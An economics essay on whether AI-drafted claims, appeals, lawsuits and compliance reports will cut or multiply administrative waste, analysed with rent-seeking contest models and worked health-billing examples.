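# Will AI reduce wasteful paperwork, billing and litigation, or increase it?

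## Transfers, waste and the institutions in dispute

In health care, law and government regulation, many people earn their living by writing requests for money or permission, and many others by writing refusals. Hospitals bill insurers, who check the bills; plaintiffs sue defendants, who file answers; and companies report to agencies, whose officials read the reports. Artificial intelligence (AI) now drafts such documents for every party at very little cost. Economists, doctors and lawyers disagree about whether society will spend less on these disputes or have more of them, and about whether cheap paperwork will entrench the rules that require it.

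Suppose a patient spends four days in an American hospital with pneumonia. The hospital's software finds low oxygen readings from the first night and suggests adding acute respiratory failure to the diagnoses, which would move the stay into a higher-paying category. An employee agrees, and the hospital submits the claim. The insurer's software compares the same readings with the insurer's own definition of respiratory failure and flags the diagnosis as unsupported, and the insurer refuses the higher rate. Such refusals sometimes arrive within seconds of submission, according to *Battle of the Bots intensifies over denials* (2026), an article from HFMA, the association of hospital finance managers. The hospital's software then drafts an appeal that cites the chart, and someone at the insurer has to read it or have a program summarize it. The outcome doesn't affect the patient's hospital care,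 which ended weeks earlier.

### Two expectations

Much of the labor in that exchange is copying, looking up and checking, so people who expect AI to lower costs have good reasons. Many refusals involve no real disagreement. *AI Cannot Fix a Broken Claims Paradigm* (2026), a commentary in a managed-care journal, relays an account that attributes rising denials to wrong data, short staffing, scattered eligibility systems and old technology. Software that catches a mistyped policy number before the claim leaves the hospital saves work for both the hospital and the insurer. AI could also save work in prior authorization, an insurer's requirement that it approve a treatment before paying for it. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that insurers approve most of these requests. A program could therefore approve the clear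 cases immediately and leave the hard ones to reviewers.

Rediger (2026) makes the broadest version of the argument in *AI as Administrative Infrastructure*, a prize-winning student essay. Rediger argues that hundreds of insurers each keep their own rules, that much of the expense lies in moving information among them, and that AI makes this cheap. The insurance group UnitedHealth projects nearly $1 billion in savings from AI in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA projects about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*.

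The same time savings could instead increase paperwork. If an appeal that took an hour takes two minutes, a hospital that used to appeal only its largest denials can appeal all of them, and an insurer that could query only one claim in ten can query every one. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology, gathered senior people from hospitals, insurers, technology firms and federal agencies in January 2026. Several of them described "bot wars", automated exchanges that multiply the messages around a single request. PHTI's account of the meeting, *Administrative AI* (2026), found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the software is included. These are the impressions of unnamed insiders, and nobody at the meeting produced a count of messages, but the impression is common. "The bots battling the bots is a real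 thing," Sachin Jain, who runs the insurer SCAN Group, told Becker's for *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*. Rediger also grants that both sides can profit from escalating while the system's total costs rise.

Insurers blame hospitals' billing tools for adding billions to health costs, while the tools' makers blame the billing system, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). Judging between them requires knowing which of any added costs count as waste.

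### Transfers and deadweight costs

If the extra diagnosis raises the pneumonia bill by, say, $100 and the insurer pays it, the hospital has $100 more and the insurer has $100 less. This is a transfer, which moves money from one party to another without using up resources.

The hospital also spends $20 on software and staff time to find the diagnosis and defend it, and the insurer spends $15 to contest it. Whoever wins, that $35 has paid for hours of skilled work that could have gone to something else. Those hours are a deadweight cost, which means resources used up, or useful activity prevented, with no matching gain to anyone.

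| Outcome | Hospital | Insurer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays the extra $100 | +$80 | −$115 | −$35 |
| Insurer refuses | −$20 | −$15 | −$35 |

It makes sense for a hospital to spend $20 for a fair chance at $100, and for an insurer to spend $15 trying to keep that money. But together they end up with $35 less than they started with, which makes the contest negative-sum. Economists use the term "rent seeking" for spending meant to capture existing wealth rather than create more.

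Higher bills also create a second deadweight cost. Insurers that expect them raise premiums for the next year, and patients who owe a percentage of the bill owe more immediately. Most of this is still a transfer from the people who pay for insurance to the hospitals, but some people respond to the higher price by dropping their coverage or skipping care. If one of them gives up a treatment that would have cost $40 to provide and was worth $60 to them, $20 of value is lost and nobody receives it, which brings the deadweight cost in the example to $55.

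There is little doubt that people drop insurance when it gets more expensive. The Congressional Budget Office expected the end of enhanced federal premium subsidies to add 2.2 million people to the uninsured in 2026 and 3.7 million in 2027, according to *National health expenditures, 2024* (Hardiman, 2026). Losing a subsidy probably raises what people pay much more than billing software will, so the estimate shows the direction of the effect but little about its size.

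Figures cited in this dispute can include transfers as well as waste. An analysis from Blue Cross Blue Shield, cited by PYMNTS, suggests that AI-assisted coding may account for more than $2 billion in extra claims spending. If that is right, most of the money moved from insurers' customers to hospitals, and only the labor behind it and the care forgone because of it were wasted. Corporate savings can also be transfers. When an insurer pays $100 less on a claim, the hospital loses $100, so there is no net saving. Transfers still matter to the people who pay them, including families facing higher premiums, but undoing a transfer does not by itself free clerks or nurses for other work.

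### When a dispute is worth its cost

It would be a mistake to count all $35 as waste in every case. If insurers paid whatever arrived, some people would bill for care that nobody delivered; PHTI cites an estimate of $59–84 billion a year for fraud and abuse even with the checks in place. One round of prior authorization costs the insurer $40–50 and the doctor or hospital $20–30, yet PHTI also cites estimates that the process cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent. (How much of that is a gain depends on how much of the refused care was useless.)

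Contesting a refusal can be just as valuable. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover many people in Medicare, the federal program for older and disabled people. By PHTI's figures, patients and doctors appeal 12 percent of these plans' prior authorization denials and win 82 percent of those appeals. Out of a hundred denials, about ten are overturned and 88 are never appealed. People presumably appeal their strongest cases, so the 82 percent rate may not apply to the other denials. But if even a quarter of those are wrong, 22 of every hundred patients denied lose coverage they were entitled to, because appealing was too much trouble or, as Mello and colleagues note, because they could not understand the insurer's letter. A tool that doubled the number of appeals here would add paperwork but might well leave society better off.

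Lawsuits, too, can be both useful and wasteful. The threat of a suit gives people a reason to keep contracts and avoid injuring others, and a judge who hears both sides will usually decide better than one who hears only one. But the benefit shrinks as the number of documents grows. The first letter explaining why a patient needed oxygen may change the decision, while the ninth probably only adds reading time. The value of an extra document depends on whether it makes the right decision more likely, which outsiders can seldom observe.

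The people involved are unreliable judges of whether their own work is wasteful. *The social cost of contestable benefits*, an economics paper on rent seeking, says the loss is hard to measure directly because data are missing and people deny that any rent seeking took place. The employee who adds respiratory failure to the bill and the reviewer who removes it disagree about whether the patient had it, but both would say they spent their time making the bill accurate.

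### How hospitals and doctors get paid

Medicare pays for a hospital stay by diagnosis-related group. The hospital reports the main diagnosis, any other diagnoses and the procedures, and software uses these to assign the stay to one of several hundred groups, each with a numerical weight. Medicare multiplies that weight by the hospital's base rate. To use round numbers for illustration, a hospital with a base rate of $7,000 would receive $4,900 for a pneumonia group weighted at 0.7, and $9,100 for pneumonia with a major complication, weighted at 1.3. Hospitals therefore have a reason to record diagnoses thoroughly. They also have a reason to limit care, because an extra day or scan usually adds nothing to the payment. Many private insurers use similar groups at rates they negotiate.

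Doctors bill office visits by existing patients at one of five levels, depending on how difficult the medical decisions were or how long the work took. Each level is worth a set number of relative value units, which reflect the doctor's work, the cost of running the practice and malpractice insurance. Medicare multiplies the units by a national dollar figure, about $33 in 2026, with adjustments for local costs. It pays about $100 for a visit worth three units and about $130 for one worth four.

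In both systems, payment depends on the written record. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how a clinician writes a note and medical coders turn it into the standard codes on the claim. An ambient scribe, which is AI software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note, is used at the first step, and coding software at the second. A fuller note can raise the payment without any change in the care. Billing for more severity or complexity than the patient's condition or care supports is upcoding, and it can be fraud. A scribe that only records what a tired doctor used to leave out breaks no rule, but it also raises coding intensity, meaning how severe or complex patients appear in the billing codes.

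When the claim arrives, the insurer's computers check that the patient was a member, that the treatment had any approval it needed and that the codes fit together. The insurer then pays, pays for a lower level of service than the one billed, asks for records, or denies the claim and gives a reason. The hospital or practice can correct and resubmit the claim, or appeal. Reworking a denied claim costs a medical practice $25 on average, according to a figure Rediger cites. The first appeal goes to the insurer, so the first adjudicator, the person who reads the filings and decides, works for one of the parties. This stage often includes a telephone call between the treating doctor and a doctor the insurer employs. Later stages vary with the plan and may involve an outside reviewer, an arbitrator or a court.

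### Lawsuits and compliance reports

Some denials do end in court. In the six months to April 2026, estates and trustees of three bankrupt health-care businesses sued at least nine insurers over denied claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Hospitals Sue Insurers in Hunt for Creditor Recoveries* (2026). The plaintiffs want $427.9 million for 32,000 patient claims, or about $13,400 a claim.

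An American civil suit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which states what happened and what the plaintiff wants. The defendant answers it or asks the judge to dismiss it. If the case survives, it enters discovery, often the most expensive stage, in which the parties demand documents from each other, send written questions and interview witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask the judge to decide without a trial. Most suits settle or otherwise end before trial, and the loser of a trial can appeal. Nearly every filing obliges somebody to respond. A defendant who ignores a complaint risks losing by default, and a judge must rule even on weak motions. Each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose, and taxpayers fund most of the judge's time, so whoever sends a document rarely pays for others to read it.

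A compliance report is a regulated organization's account of how it has followed a rule. Banks report suspicious transactions, factories report their emissions, and hospitals report the quality of their care. There is usually no opposing party. An official reads the report or files it unread, and can ask questions, impose a fine or withdraw a permit. The volume can be large. McKinsey's *Administrative simplification*, a consultancy briefing from about 2021, counted more than 1,700 quality measures in the reporting rules of the agency that runs Medicare, and estimated that a physician's weekly reporting takes as much time as nine patient visits.

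Hospitals also send Medicare a yearly cost report. Researchers examined these reports for over 5,600 hospitals from 2010 to 2024 and judged them too imprecise and inaccurate to guide cuts in administrative costs, according to *Fixing the Bill*, a summary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

### What administration costs, and how much is avoidable

That gap is one reason the estimates range so widely. Most writers put administration at 15 to 30 percent of US health spending. Hardiman reports an official total of $5,278.6 billion for 2024, so that range comes to roughly $790 billion to $1.6 trillion a year. Rediger's figure of $600 billion to $1 trillion appears to rest on older totals. The official accounts separate out only part of this spending: $306.0 billion that private insurers kept after paying benefits, which includes their profits and taxes,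 and $66.1 billion for running government programs. They count the billing and coding departments of hospitals and doctors as medical care.

Rediger uses an estimate that as much as half of administrative spending may be excess, which would be about $400–790 billion at 2024 spending. McKinsey more cautiously estimated that administration made up a quarter of all health spending and that known methods could eliminate $265 billion of it, or 28 percent, within three years. A 2022 brief in the journal *Health Affairs*, summarized in Fierce Healthcare's *Wasteful administrative spending costs US healthcare up to $570B a year*, called much of administrative spending "necessary and efficient".

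Only part of the trillion-dollar total relates to disputes, since it also covers payroll, enrollment and call centers. Hospitals and doctors spent $25.7 billion on adjudicating claims in 2023, according to a figure from the company Premier in the American Hospital Association's article *Should You Automate to Resolve Health Claim Denials?* (2025). That figure excludes insurers' spending and the hours clinicians spend writing notes with billing in mind. Even so, the sums directly at stake in claim disputes are probably far smaller than the total.

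### Three measures of saving

Claims that AI reduces or increases waste may refer to any of three quantities. The easiest to measure is the time saved by the user. One study that GAO cites found that AI scribes cut clinicians' documentation time by 20 percent, or two minutes per appointment. At that rate, a physician would save two hours in sixty appointments, but PHTI puts the saving at about two hours per physician per year. The lower average may include many doctors who rarely use the scribe, but the difference shows that even this measure is unsettled.

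The effect of AI also depends on how it changes the volume of filings, in both number and length. In the earlier example, the hospital and insurer spent $35 on their $100 dispute. If AI halves the cost of every document and they write as many as before, they spend $17.50. If they write twice as many, they spend $35 again, and if they write three times as many, they spend $52.50, even though every employee could truthfully report that a letter takes half as long as before.

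Whether AI reduces waste depends on the total resources that both sides and the adjudicator use, including software, weighed against any improvement in the decisions. This total is also the hardest figure to obtain, because the hospital's share is in its own accounts, the insurer's is in the accounts of a competitor or adversary, and the judge's is in a public budget that does not record hours by dispute.

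## Contest models: what happens to spending when effort gets cheaper

Economists who study rent seeking have long lacked these accounts too. In *Rent Seeking*, Hillman and Long (2017) describe two alternatives, estimating the losses indirectly or using a contest model to work out what sensible contestants would spend. In a contest model, each side's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to the others'. In the simplest version, making effort ten times cheaper doesn't change total spending.

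### From monopoly to contests

In the 1950s and early 1960s, most economists' estimates of what monopolies and tariffs cost society were well under 1 percent of national income. They counted only the purchases that high prices prevented, and treated the monopolist's extra profit as a transfer. In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008), the economist Gordon Tullock argued that these estimates left out the money firms spend to win such profits. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gives the example of a firm that can force out its competitors for $99 and then earn a monopoly profit of $100. The firm will do so, and its books will show a profit of $1 because it spent the other $99 on forcing them out.

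Krueger (1974), in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, gave rent-seeking its name and estimated the value of the government privileges people compete for. Her main example was import licenses. Where a government handed them out in proportion to factory size, firms had a reason to build capacity they didn't need, even if the total number of licenses never changed. She valued all such privileges at 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and import licenses alone at about 15 percent of Turkey's in 1968. If people keep joining the competition until it pays no better than ordinary work, the resources they waste equal the value of the licenses. But her figures measure only the value of the privileges, and she conceded that the competition for them was nearly impossible to observe.

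Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, derives this equality by assuming that firms compete freely for the monopoly, so none expects to profit from seeking it, and that the cost of seeking it stays constant. Under these assumptions, the firms together spend as much as the monopoly is worth. Economists call this full rent dissipation. Rent dissipation is the share of a prize's value that contestants together spend trying to win it.

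On that view, the parties to a $10,000 insurance dispute would spend $10,000 in total, whatever a letter costs to write. Tullock himself objected in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted 2001) that full dissipation was "not necessarily true", because the average cost of effort can differ from the cost of a little more effort. The contest model named after him shows how much two parties would spend.

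### Two parties and a $10,000 claim

Suppose a hospital and an insurer disagree about $10,000. Each can file as many units of effort as it likes, where a unit might be a letter, a page of argument or an annotated extract from the chart. If the hospital files x₁ units and the insurer files x₂, the hospital's chance of winning is

x₁ / (x₁ + x₂).

Filing is therefore like buying lottery tickets. A contest success function is a formula that turns the parties' efforts into chances of winning. The textbook *An Introduction to Contests* notes that the same formula can also describe how the parties share a prize, which suits disputes that end in a settlement.

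Call the prize V and the cost of a unit c. The hospital expects to gain V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂) and pays c·x₁. One more unit raises its chance by about x₂/(x₁ + x₂)², so it should keep filing as long as V times that amount is more than c. The insurer makes the same calculation. Since both face the same cost and the same prize, they stop at the same number of units, x, where

V / (4x) = c, and so x = V / (4c).

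Each side spends c × V/(4c) = V/4, so its spending does not depend on c, the cost of a unit of effort. Together the two sides spend half the prize, V.

If the prize V is worth $10,000 and each unit of effort costs c = $100, each side files 25 units and spends $2,500. If AI cuts the cost per unit to $10, each side files 250 units and still spends $2,500.

Neither side keeps any of the savings, because the lower cost gives each a reason to file more. When both sides file 25 units, a 26th would raise the hospital's chance of winning from 50 to just under 51 percent, which is worth about $98. The hospital would not file that unit at a cost of $100, but it would at $10. If the insurer stayed at 25, the hospital would do best to file 133 units and win 84 percent of the time. But the insurer has the same reason to file more, and they stop only at 250 each, where the next unit is worth just under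 $10. If both could hold themselves to 25 units, they would save $4,500 between them, but each would profit by breaking the agreement.

*Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020) covers contestants who care less about each additional dollar they win. This changes how much of the prize they spend, but c still drops out of the formula, provided that every unit of effort costs the same as the one before.

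An adjudicator also has to read the filings. If reading each unit costs $20, the total reading cost is $1,000 when the parties file 50 units between them and $10,000 when they file 500. With reading included, the dispute's cost to society rises from $6,000 to $15,000, which is 50% more than the sum in dispute. In court, taxpayers bear most of the reading cost, but an insurer pays to read appeals of its own decisions and might give in on some weak claims to avoid that expense.

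### When one side gets AI first

Hospitals and insurers rarely buy the same tools in the same month. Suppose that the hospital's cost has fallen to $10 while the insurer still pays $100. The same reasoning, with a separate cost for each side, gives total spending of

2V·c₁·c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)².

In *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, Cornes and Hartley (2002) derive an equivalent formula and point out that total spending can become an arbitrarily small share of the prize if the two sides are unequal enough. In this example, total spending falls to about $1,650. Each side spends $826, which buys the hospital 83 units and the insurer eight. The insurer doesn't file a ninth because, against the hospital's 83, it would be worth less than the $100 it costs.

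| | Units filed | Spent by the parties | Spent on reading | Total | Hospital's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay $100 a unit | 50 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 | 50% |
| Hospital pays $10, insurer $100 | 91 | $1,650 | $1,820 | $3,470 | 91% |
| Both pay $10 a unit | 500 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 50% |

The hospital has a strong reason to buy the software. If it does so alone, its expected gain, after its own costs, rises from $2,500 to about $8,260, while the insurer's falls from $2,500 to about $80. The insurer then has to buy it too, which returns both gains to $2,500 but leaves the adjudicator with ten times as much to read as at the start.

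A researcher who measured costs while only hospitals had the tools would find a real saving, but it would be wrong to project that saving forward. Spending is low in the middle row because the insurer has nearly given up. As a result, the hospital wins 91 percent of these disputes however good or bad its claims are, a harm that no budget records.

### More contestants and more disputes

In a contest for a prize V, n equal contestants spend a total of (n − 1)V/n. If the prize is $10,000, two contestants spend $5,000, five spend $8,000, and ten spend $9,000. The number of contestants hardly matters for an insurance claim, which still involves one hospital and one insurer. It matters more for research grants, permits and other prizes that anyone may apply for. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in research-funding proposals that people associate with AI, and warns that the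 cost of effort in such contests might come close to zero. The paper leaves the analysis to future work because the existing model doesn't cover AI that replaces or assists a contestant's own effort.

Contestants usually have to spend money or time to enter, for example on a software subscription or on learning the rules. Cornes and Hartley count this as part of total spending, which makes a small number of contestants much less reassuring. Suppose the prize is $10,000 and entering costs $400. Contestants keep joining until another would lose money, which happens after five. They spend $8,000 on filings and $2,000 on entry, which together equal the prize. If entry costs $100, ten join and spend $9,000 on filings and $1,000 on entry, so cheaper entry shifts spending to filings without reducing the total.

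When drafting takes less effort, it is more likely to bring new disputes to court than to add parties to an existing one. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models a person who can hire a lawyer, go to court without one, or drop the matter. For example, suppose a lawyer costs $6,000 and wins 70 percent of the time, while people who represent themselves put in $2,000 worth of drafting effort and win 40 percent of the time. People then drop matters worth less than $5,000, represent themselves in matters worth between $5,000 and about $13,300, and hire a lawyer for anything above that.

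AI that removes 90 percent of the drafting effort lowers the bottom threshold to $500 and raises the top one to about $19,300. Matters worth between $500 and $5,000 now reach the court, and each takes up a defendant's and a judge's time. But people with matters worth between $13,300 and $19,300 now put in $200 worth of their own effort instead of paying a lawyer $6,000, which saves resources. The net effect depends on how many matters lie in each range, and small grievances are presumably much more common than large ones. The model holds the chances of winning fixed, so it leaves out any response by defendants.

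### How much an extra document counts

In the basic model, doubling your filings doubles your odds. Real adjudicators may respond less strongly to volume, or more strongly. Economists represent this with an exponent, r, so the hospital's chance of winning is x₁ʳ/(x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ). Two equal parties then spend a total of r·V/2. If r is one half, they spend $2,500 on our claim; if it is 2, they spend the full $10,000. Hillman and Long report that when the bigger spender always wins, equal contestants together spend the full value of the prize on average, however many there are. At the other extreme, if a judge looks only at the wording of the contract, the parties have little reason to file anything else.

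AI could move r in either direction. It could fall if reviewers stop giving weight to forty polished pages because they know anyone can produce them, or rise if tired reviewers approve whatever comes with the most attachments. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), a model of AI in scientific peer review, is one of the few analyses in which the evaluator's effort determines how hard authors compete. Standard contest models treat the evaluator's effort as fixed. The paper adds that AI makes it easy to write something that looks like a review without doing the work.

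How steeply costs rise with effort matters as well as their level. If the cost is proportional to the amount of effort raised to the power γ, two equal parties competing for a prize worth V together spend V/(2γ), according to *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026). In an appeals office with three employees, each additional letter probably costs more, because the hundredth letter of the week requires overtime or a less experienced writer. Software writes the hundredth letter as cheaply as the first. If AI thereby lowers γ from 2 to 1, the parties' combined spending on a $10,000 prize doubles from $2,500 to $5,000. This effect seems neglected to me, since most of the discussion is about the price of the average letter.

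Hausken (2016), in *Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, gives a reason to expect the opposite. In his model each side can fight in several ways at once, and having more ways lowers total spending because each side swaps costly effort for cheap effort. Suppose that a letter by a human expert still costs $100, and that AI drafts cost $10 but lose force in numbers, so that 25 drafts count as much as five letters and 100 drafts count as much as ten. Each side then replaces five of its 25 letters with 25 drafts and spends $2,250 instead of $2,500. If drafts fall to $5, it replaces ten letters with 100 drafts and spends $2,000. The parties do save money here. But the adjudicator now has 90 documents to read, and then 230, so at $20 each the total cost to society still rises from $6,000 to $6,300 and then to $8,600. (Hausken notes that earlier work found more spending, not less, where every kind of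 effort is indispensable.)

### Bigger claims and better decisions

Billing disputes also differ from the basic model because the hospital's effort can enlarge the prize, as the extra diagnosis did for the pneumonia bill. Suppose each unit the hospital files adds $5 to the claim. When units cost $100, this has little effect, and the parties together spend about $5,130. When units cost $10, the hospital files 414 and the insurer 293, the claim grows to about $12,070, and the parties together spend about $7,070. In this case, cheaper effort raises the parties' own spending, even without counting the cost of reading what they file.

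The model so far leaves out the merits of the claim. Suppose the hospital has the better case, so that each unit of its effort counts as much as three of the insurer's. If both sides face the same costs, the hospital wins 75 percent of the time, whether a unit costs $100 or $10, because both sides increase their effort in the same proportion when it gets cheaper. If only the insurer has AI, and so pays $10 a unit while the hospital pays $100, the insurer wins 77 percent of the time despite having the worse case. A hospital or patient with a good claim but no AI therefore has much to gain from adopting it, even if that is expensive for society.

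Extra documents can improve decisions if they contain information the adjudicator didn't have. In the original example, going from 50 units to 500 costs society an additional $9,000. Cutting the rate of wrong decisions from 20 to 10 percent would justify that cost only if each wrong decision did more than $90,000 of harm beyond the transfer itself. Harm that large is conceivable in a dispute over whether a patient gets cancer treatment, but hard to imagine in the dispute over the pneumonia bill.

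### Cheaper reading, caps and fixed forms

Adjudicators can use AI too. If it cuts their cost of reading a unit from $20 to $2, reading 500 units costs $1,000. The dispute then costs $6,000 in total, as it did before AI, even though everyone involved is ten times as productive.

At ten cents a unit, the formula has each side filing 25,000 units over a $10,000 claim, but the adjudicator would stop reading or limit what the parties may send long before that point. With a limit of 25 units a side at the example's original price of $10 a unit, each party would spend $250, reading at $20 a unit would cost $1,000, and the total would drop from $15,000 to $1,500. Hillman and Long describe a similar result for contests that the biggest spender wins, where a low enough ceiling leads everyone to spend up to the ceiling and keeps total spending below the value of the prize. In practice the parties may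 write longer units or spend the money on telephone calls and expert opinions instead, and a strict limit can exclude the one document that would have settled the matter.

In the limiting case, rules fix the length of a form, and spending falls in proportion to the cost of a page. Suppose an agency requires a 25-page report from a company, and nobody gains anything from a 26th page. If the cost of a page falls from $100 to $10, the company's bill falls from $2,500 to $250, the 90 percent saving that people who expect AI to cut paperwork would predict. An eligibility check or a routine prior authorization request is close to this case, at least until somebody contests the answer. The agency could respond by demanding longer reports, but it would then be changing the rules, not competing in a contest.

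Most real paperwork probably lies between the fixed form, where filings don't rise at all, and the open contest, where a tenfold fall in the cost of writing brings a tenfold rise in filings. Society breaks even at a rise well below tenfold because reading has not become cheaper. In the example, writing and reading a unit used to cost $120 and now costs $30, so the old total of $6,000 pays for 200 units instead of 50. AI therefore saves resources if filings less than quadruple and wastes them if filings more than quadruple, even though the parties themselves spend less than before at any rise below tenfold.

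### Do people spend what the model implies?

Outside the laboratory, people often seem to spend far less than the prize would justify. Economists call this the Tullock paradox, because Tullock often remarked on how little lobbyists spend to win very valuable favors. Part of the gap comes from expecting contestants to spend as much as the prize is worth, when two equal parties in his model together spend only half that. Unequal stakes lower the figure further. By a formula in Hillman and Long, if winning is worth $10,000 to one side and $1,000 to the other, they spend only about $910 between them. Risk aversion and uncertainty about the number of rivals also affect spending.

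Tullock's own explanations for the modest sums spent on lobbying were political. Voters punish open giveaways, so politicians deliver favors in roundabout forms. Lobbies also usually seek benefits for a whole group, whose members are tempted to leave the work to each other. Neither explanation fits a hospital that appeals its own claim and keeps all the money, so low spending on lobbying is weak evidence that spending on billing disputes will stay low. Some lobbying spending may also go unobserved.

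In laboratory contests, by contrast, people put in more effort than the model predicts. Dickson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people competing for shares of a prize put in about 30 percent more, which on the $10,000 claim would mean spending $6,500 instead of $5,000. Researchers have suggested that subjects enjoy winning, make systematic mistakes or act on impulse. Dickson and colleagues propose that each additional dollar matters less to people than the one before, so they fight harder, in proportion, over small sums like those in a laboratory than over large ones. This would explain both findings.

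A hospital's appeals department has a budget and a manager, which should restrain impulsive spending, though professionals also like to win. Both anomalies concern the level of spending, so the model could be wrong about that level by a third or more and still correctly predict that spending doesn't change when effort gets cheaper.

### What records could show

The open contest and the fixed form lead to different expectations about what happens after drafting costs fall by 90 percent.

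| What to measure | Open contest | Fixed form |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per dispute, once both sides have AI | About ten times as many | No change |
| The parties' spending per dollar in dispute | No lasting change | Down 90 percent |
| The adjudicator's workload | Up with the number of documents | No change |
| Success rate of the side that adopts first | Up, then back to the old level | No change |

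The success rate is perhaps the most useful of these, because courts and insurers record outcomes more reliably than anyone records costs. If hospitals that buy appeal software win more often, but lose that advantage once insurers buy their own, error correction alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. A lasting improvement would suggest better claims or fewer mistakes. Studies therefore need to track when both sides adopt the software, and a study that ends before the insurers' software has had time to affect results cannot distinguish a temporary gain from a lasting one.

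Researchers can also test the contest model by comparing disputes of different sizes. In the model, the number of documents each side files is proportional to the money at stake, so AI should add the most documents to large claims and the fewest where a rule limits their number. New entrants would mainly add small disputes that nobody used to pursue. To separate the two effects, researchers need to count both the disputes and the documents in each one, since a court could receive the same number of lawsuits as last year but have ten times as much to read.

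## Models of lost production and of paperwork as a filter

A contest model shows what two parties spend on a dispute but leaves out what else they could do with their time. A nurse who reviews claims for an insurer, for example, could be looking after patients instead, and AI might make her better at both jobs. Glode and Ordoñez (2024), in *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*, model firms that divide their resources between producing and taking from each other. When technology makes every firm better at both, the firms put a larger share of their resources into taking, even if the technology helps production far more.

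### Producing and appropriating

Two rival firms have the same fixed supply of resources, which might be their staff. Firm 1 assigns s₁ of its staff to producing something of value and the rest, x₁, to appropriation, which means taking part of what firm 2 has produced. Firm 2 does the same with s₂ and x₂. If π(s) is what a firm produces and α(x) is the fraction it takes of its rival's output, firm 1 ends up with

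π(s₁)·[1 − α(x₂)] + π(s₂)·α(x₁).

The first term is the output firm 1 keeps after firm 2 takes a share, and the second is what firm 1 takes from firm 2. The amounts taken are transfers, and the deadweight cost is the output that the x₁ and x₂ staff would otherwise have produced.

To bring in technology, write output as P·y(s) and the fraction taken as A·a(x), where P measures how good the industry's production technology is and A how good its appropriation technology is. Each firm moves staff between the two jobs until one more worker would bring in the same amount in either. For firm 1, that point comes when

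P·y′(s₁)·[1 − A·a(x₂)] = P·y(s₂)·A·a′(x₁),

where y′ and a′ stand for what one more worker adds. P appears on both sides, so it cancels. Better production technology makes a worker more valuable in production, but it also gives the rival more output to take, and the two effects are exactly proportional. A doesn't cancel. When it rises, an extra worker in appropriation takes more, and the firm keeps less of what an extra worker in production makes, so both effects push staff toward appropriation.

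This depends on the whole industry improving together. If only one firm gets better at production, it can gain more by producing but can take no more from its rival, so it moves staff into production.

### When society gains and when it loses

Square roots make the model easy to solve. Let each firm have one unit of resources, and let y(s) = √s and a(x) = √x. Since the firms are alike, the condition becomes √x·(1 − A√x) = A·(1 − x), which simplifies to √x = A. The share of resources that goes to appropriation is therefore A². (A 2022 draft by Glode and Ordoñez, under the same title, gives the general formula for functions of this kind.)

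If P is 100 and A is 0.3, each firm spends 9 percent of its resources on appropriation and produces 95.4. Putting another 1 percent of resources into production would add about 0.52 of output, of which the firm would keep 91 percent, or 0.48. Putting that 1 percent into appropriation would also bring in 0.48. If P doubles, both gains double to 0.95 and firms don't shift any resources. But if A rises to 0.5 while P stays at 100, the extra 1 percent would initially bring in 0.80 in appropriation and only 0.45 in production. Firms then shift resources until 25 percent go to appropriation.

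| Production technology | Appropriation technology | Share spent on appropriation | Output per firm | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 9% | 95.4 | (start) |
| 200 | 0.3 | 9% | 190.8 | +100% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 25% | 173.2 | +82% |
| 110 | 0.5 | 25% | 95.3 | about 0 |
| 105 | 0.5 | 25% | 90.9 | −5% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 25% | 86.6 | −9% |

In the third row, society gains a great deal, although waste also grows. Without appropriation, each firm would have produced 100 at the start and 200 afterwards, so the output lost to appropriation rises from 4.6 to 26.8, nearly six times as much. AI could therefore multiply wasteful work and still make people much better off.

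Society loses if production technology improves by less than about 10 percent while appropriation technology makes the same jump. This could happen in health care, where software can already write an appeal in seconds but a nurse still needs about as long as before to change a dressing. But AI that speeds up diagnosis or drug discovery would improve production technology too, perhaps by a lot.

Even equal progress in both technologies can eventually reduce output. If P and A rise in the same proportion, output in the square-root example grows until A reaches 0.71 and then falls. Raising A from 0.6 to 0.8 and P by the same one third leaves output unchanged. Glode and Ordoñez use different functions and also find a range in which output falls. Solving their equations puts the peak at about 0.97 on a scale that ends at 1, and output then falls by only about 1 percent. At the peak, firms spend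 half of their resources on appropriation in the square-root example and almost four fifths in Glode and Ordoñez's model. Administration as a whole takes a much smaller share of American health spending, so equal progress there would probably still raise output. The more realistic danger is that AI improves paperwork much faster than care.

### Do billing disputes fit the model?

In the basic contest model, equal progress doesn't change spending because each side's odds stay the same. In this model, equal progress lets both sides take more, so they devote more staff to taking. The basic model fits better if AI helps people argue about a given sum, and this one fits better if AI helps them find new sums to argue about, as the hospital did when it added respiratory failure to the pneumonia bill.

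Glode and Ordoñez state that, in general, their result requires technology to raise the return to appropriation by a larger proportion than the return to production. Each return depends on both how much an extra worker achieves in that job and how much the job's results matter for profits. The condition fails, for example, if technology improves production but not appropriation. It can also fail if the amount a firm takes doesn't depend on how much its rival produces.

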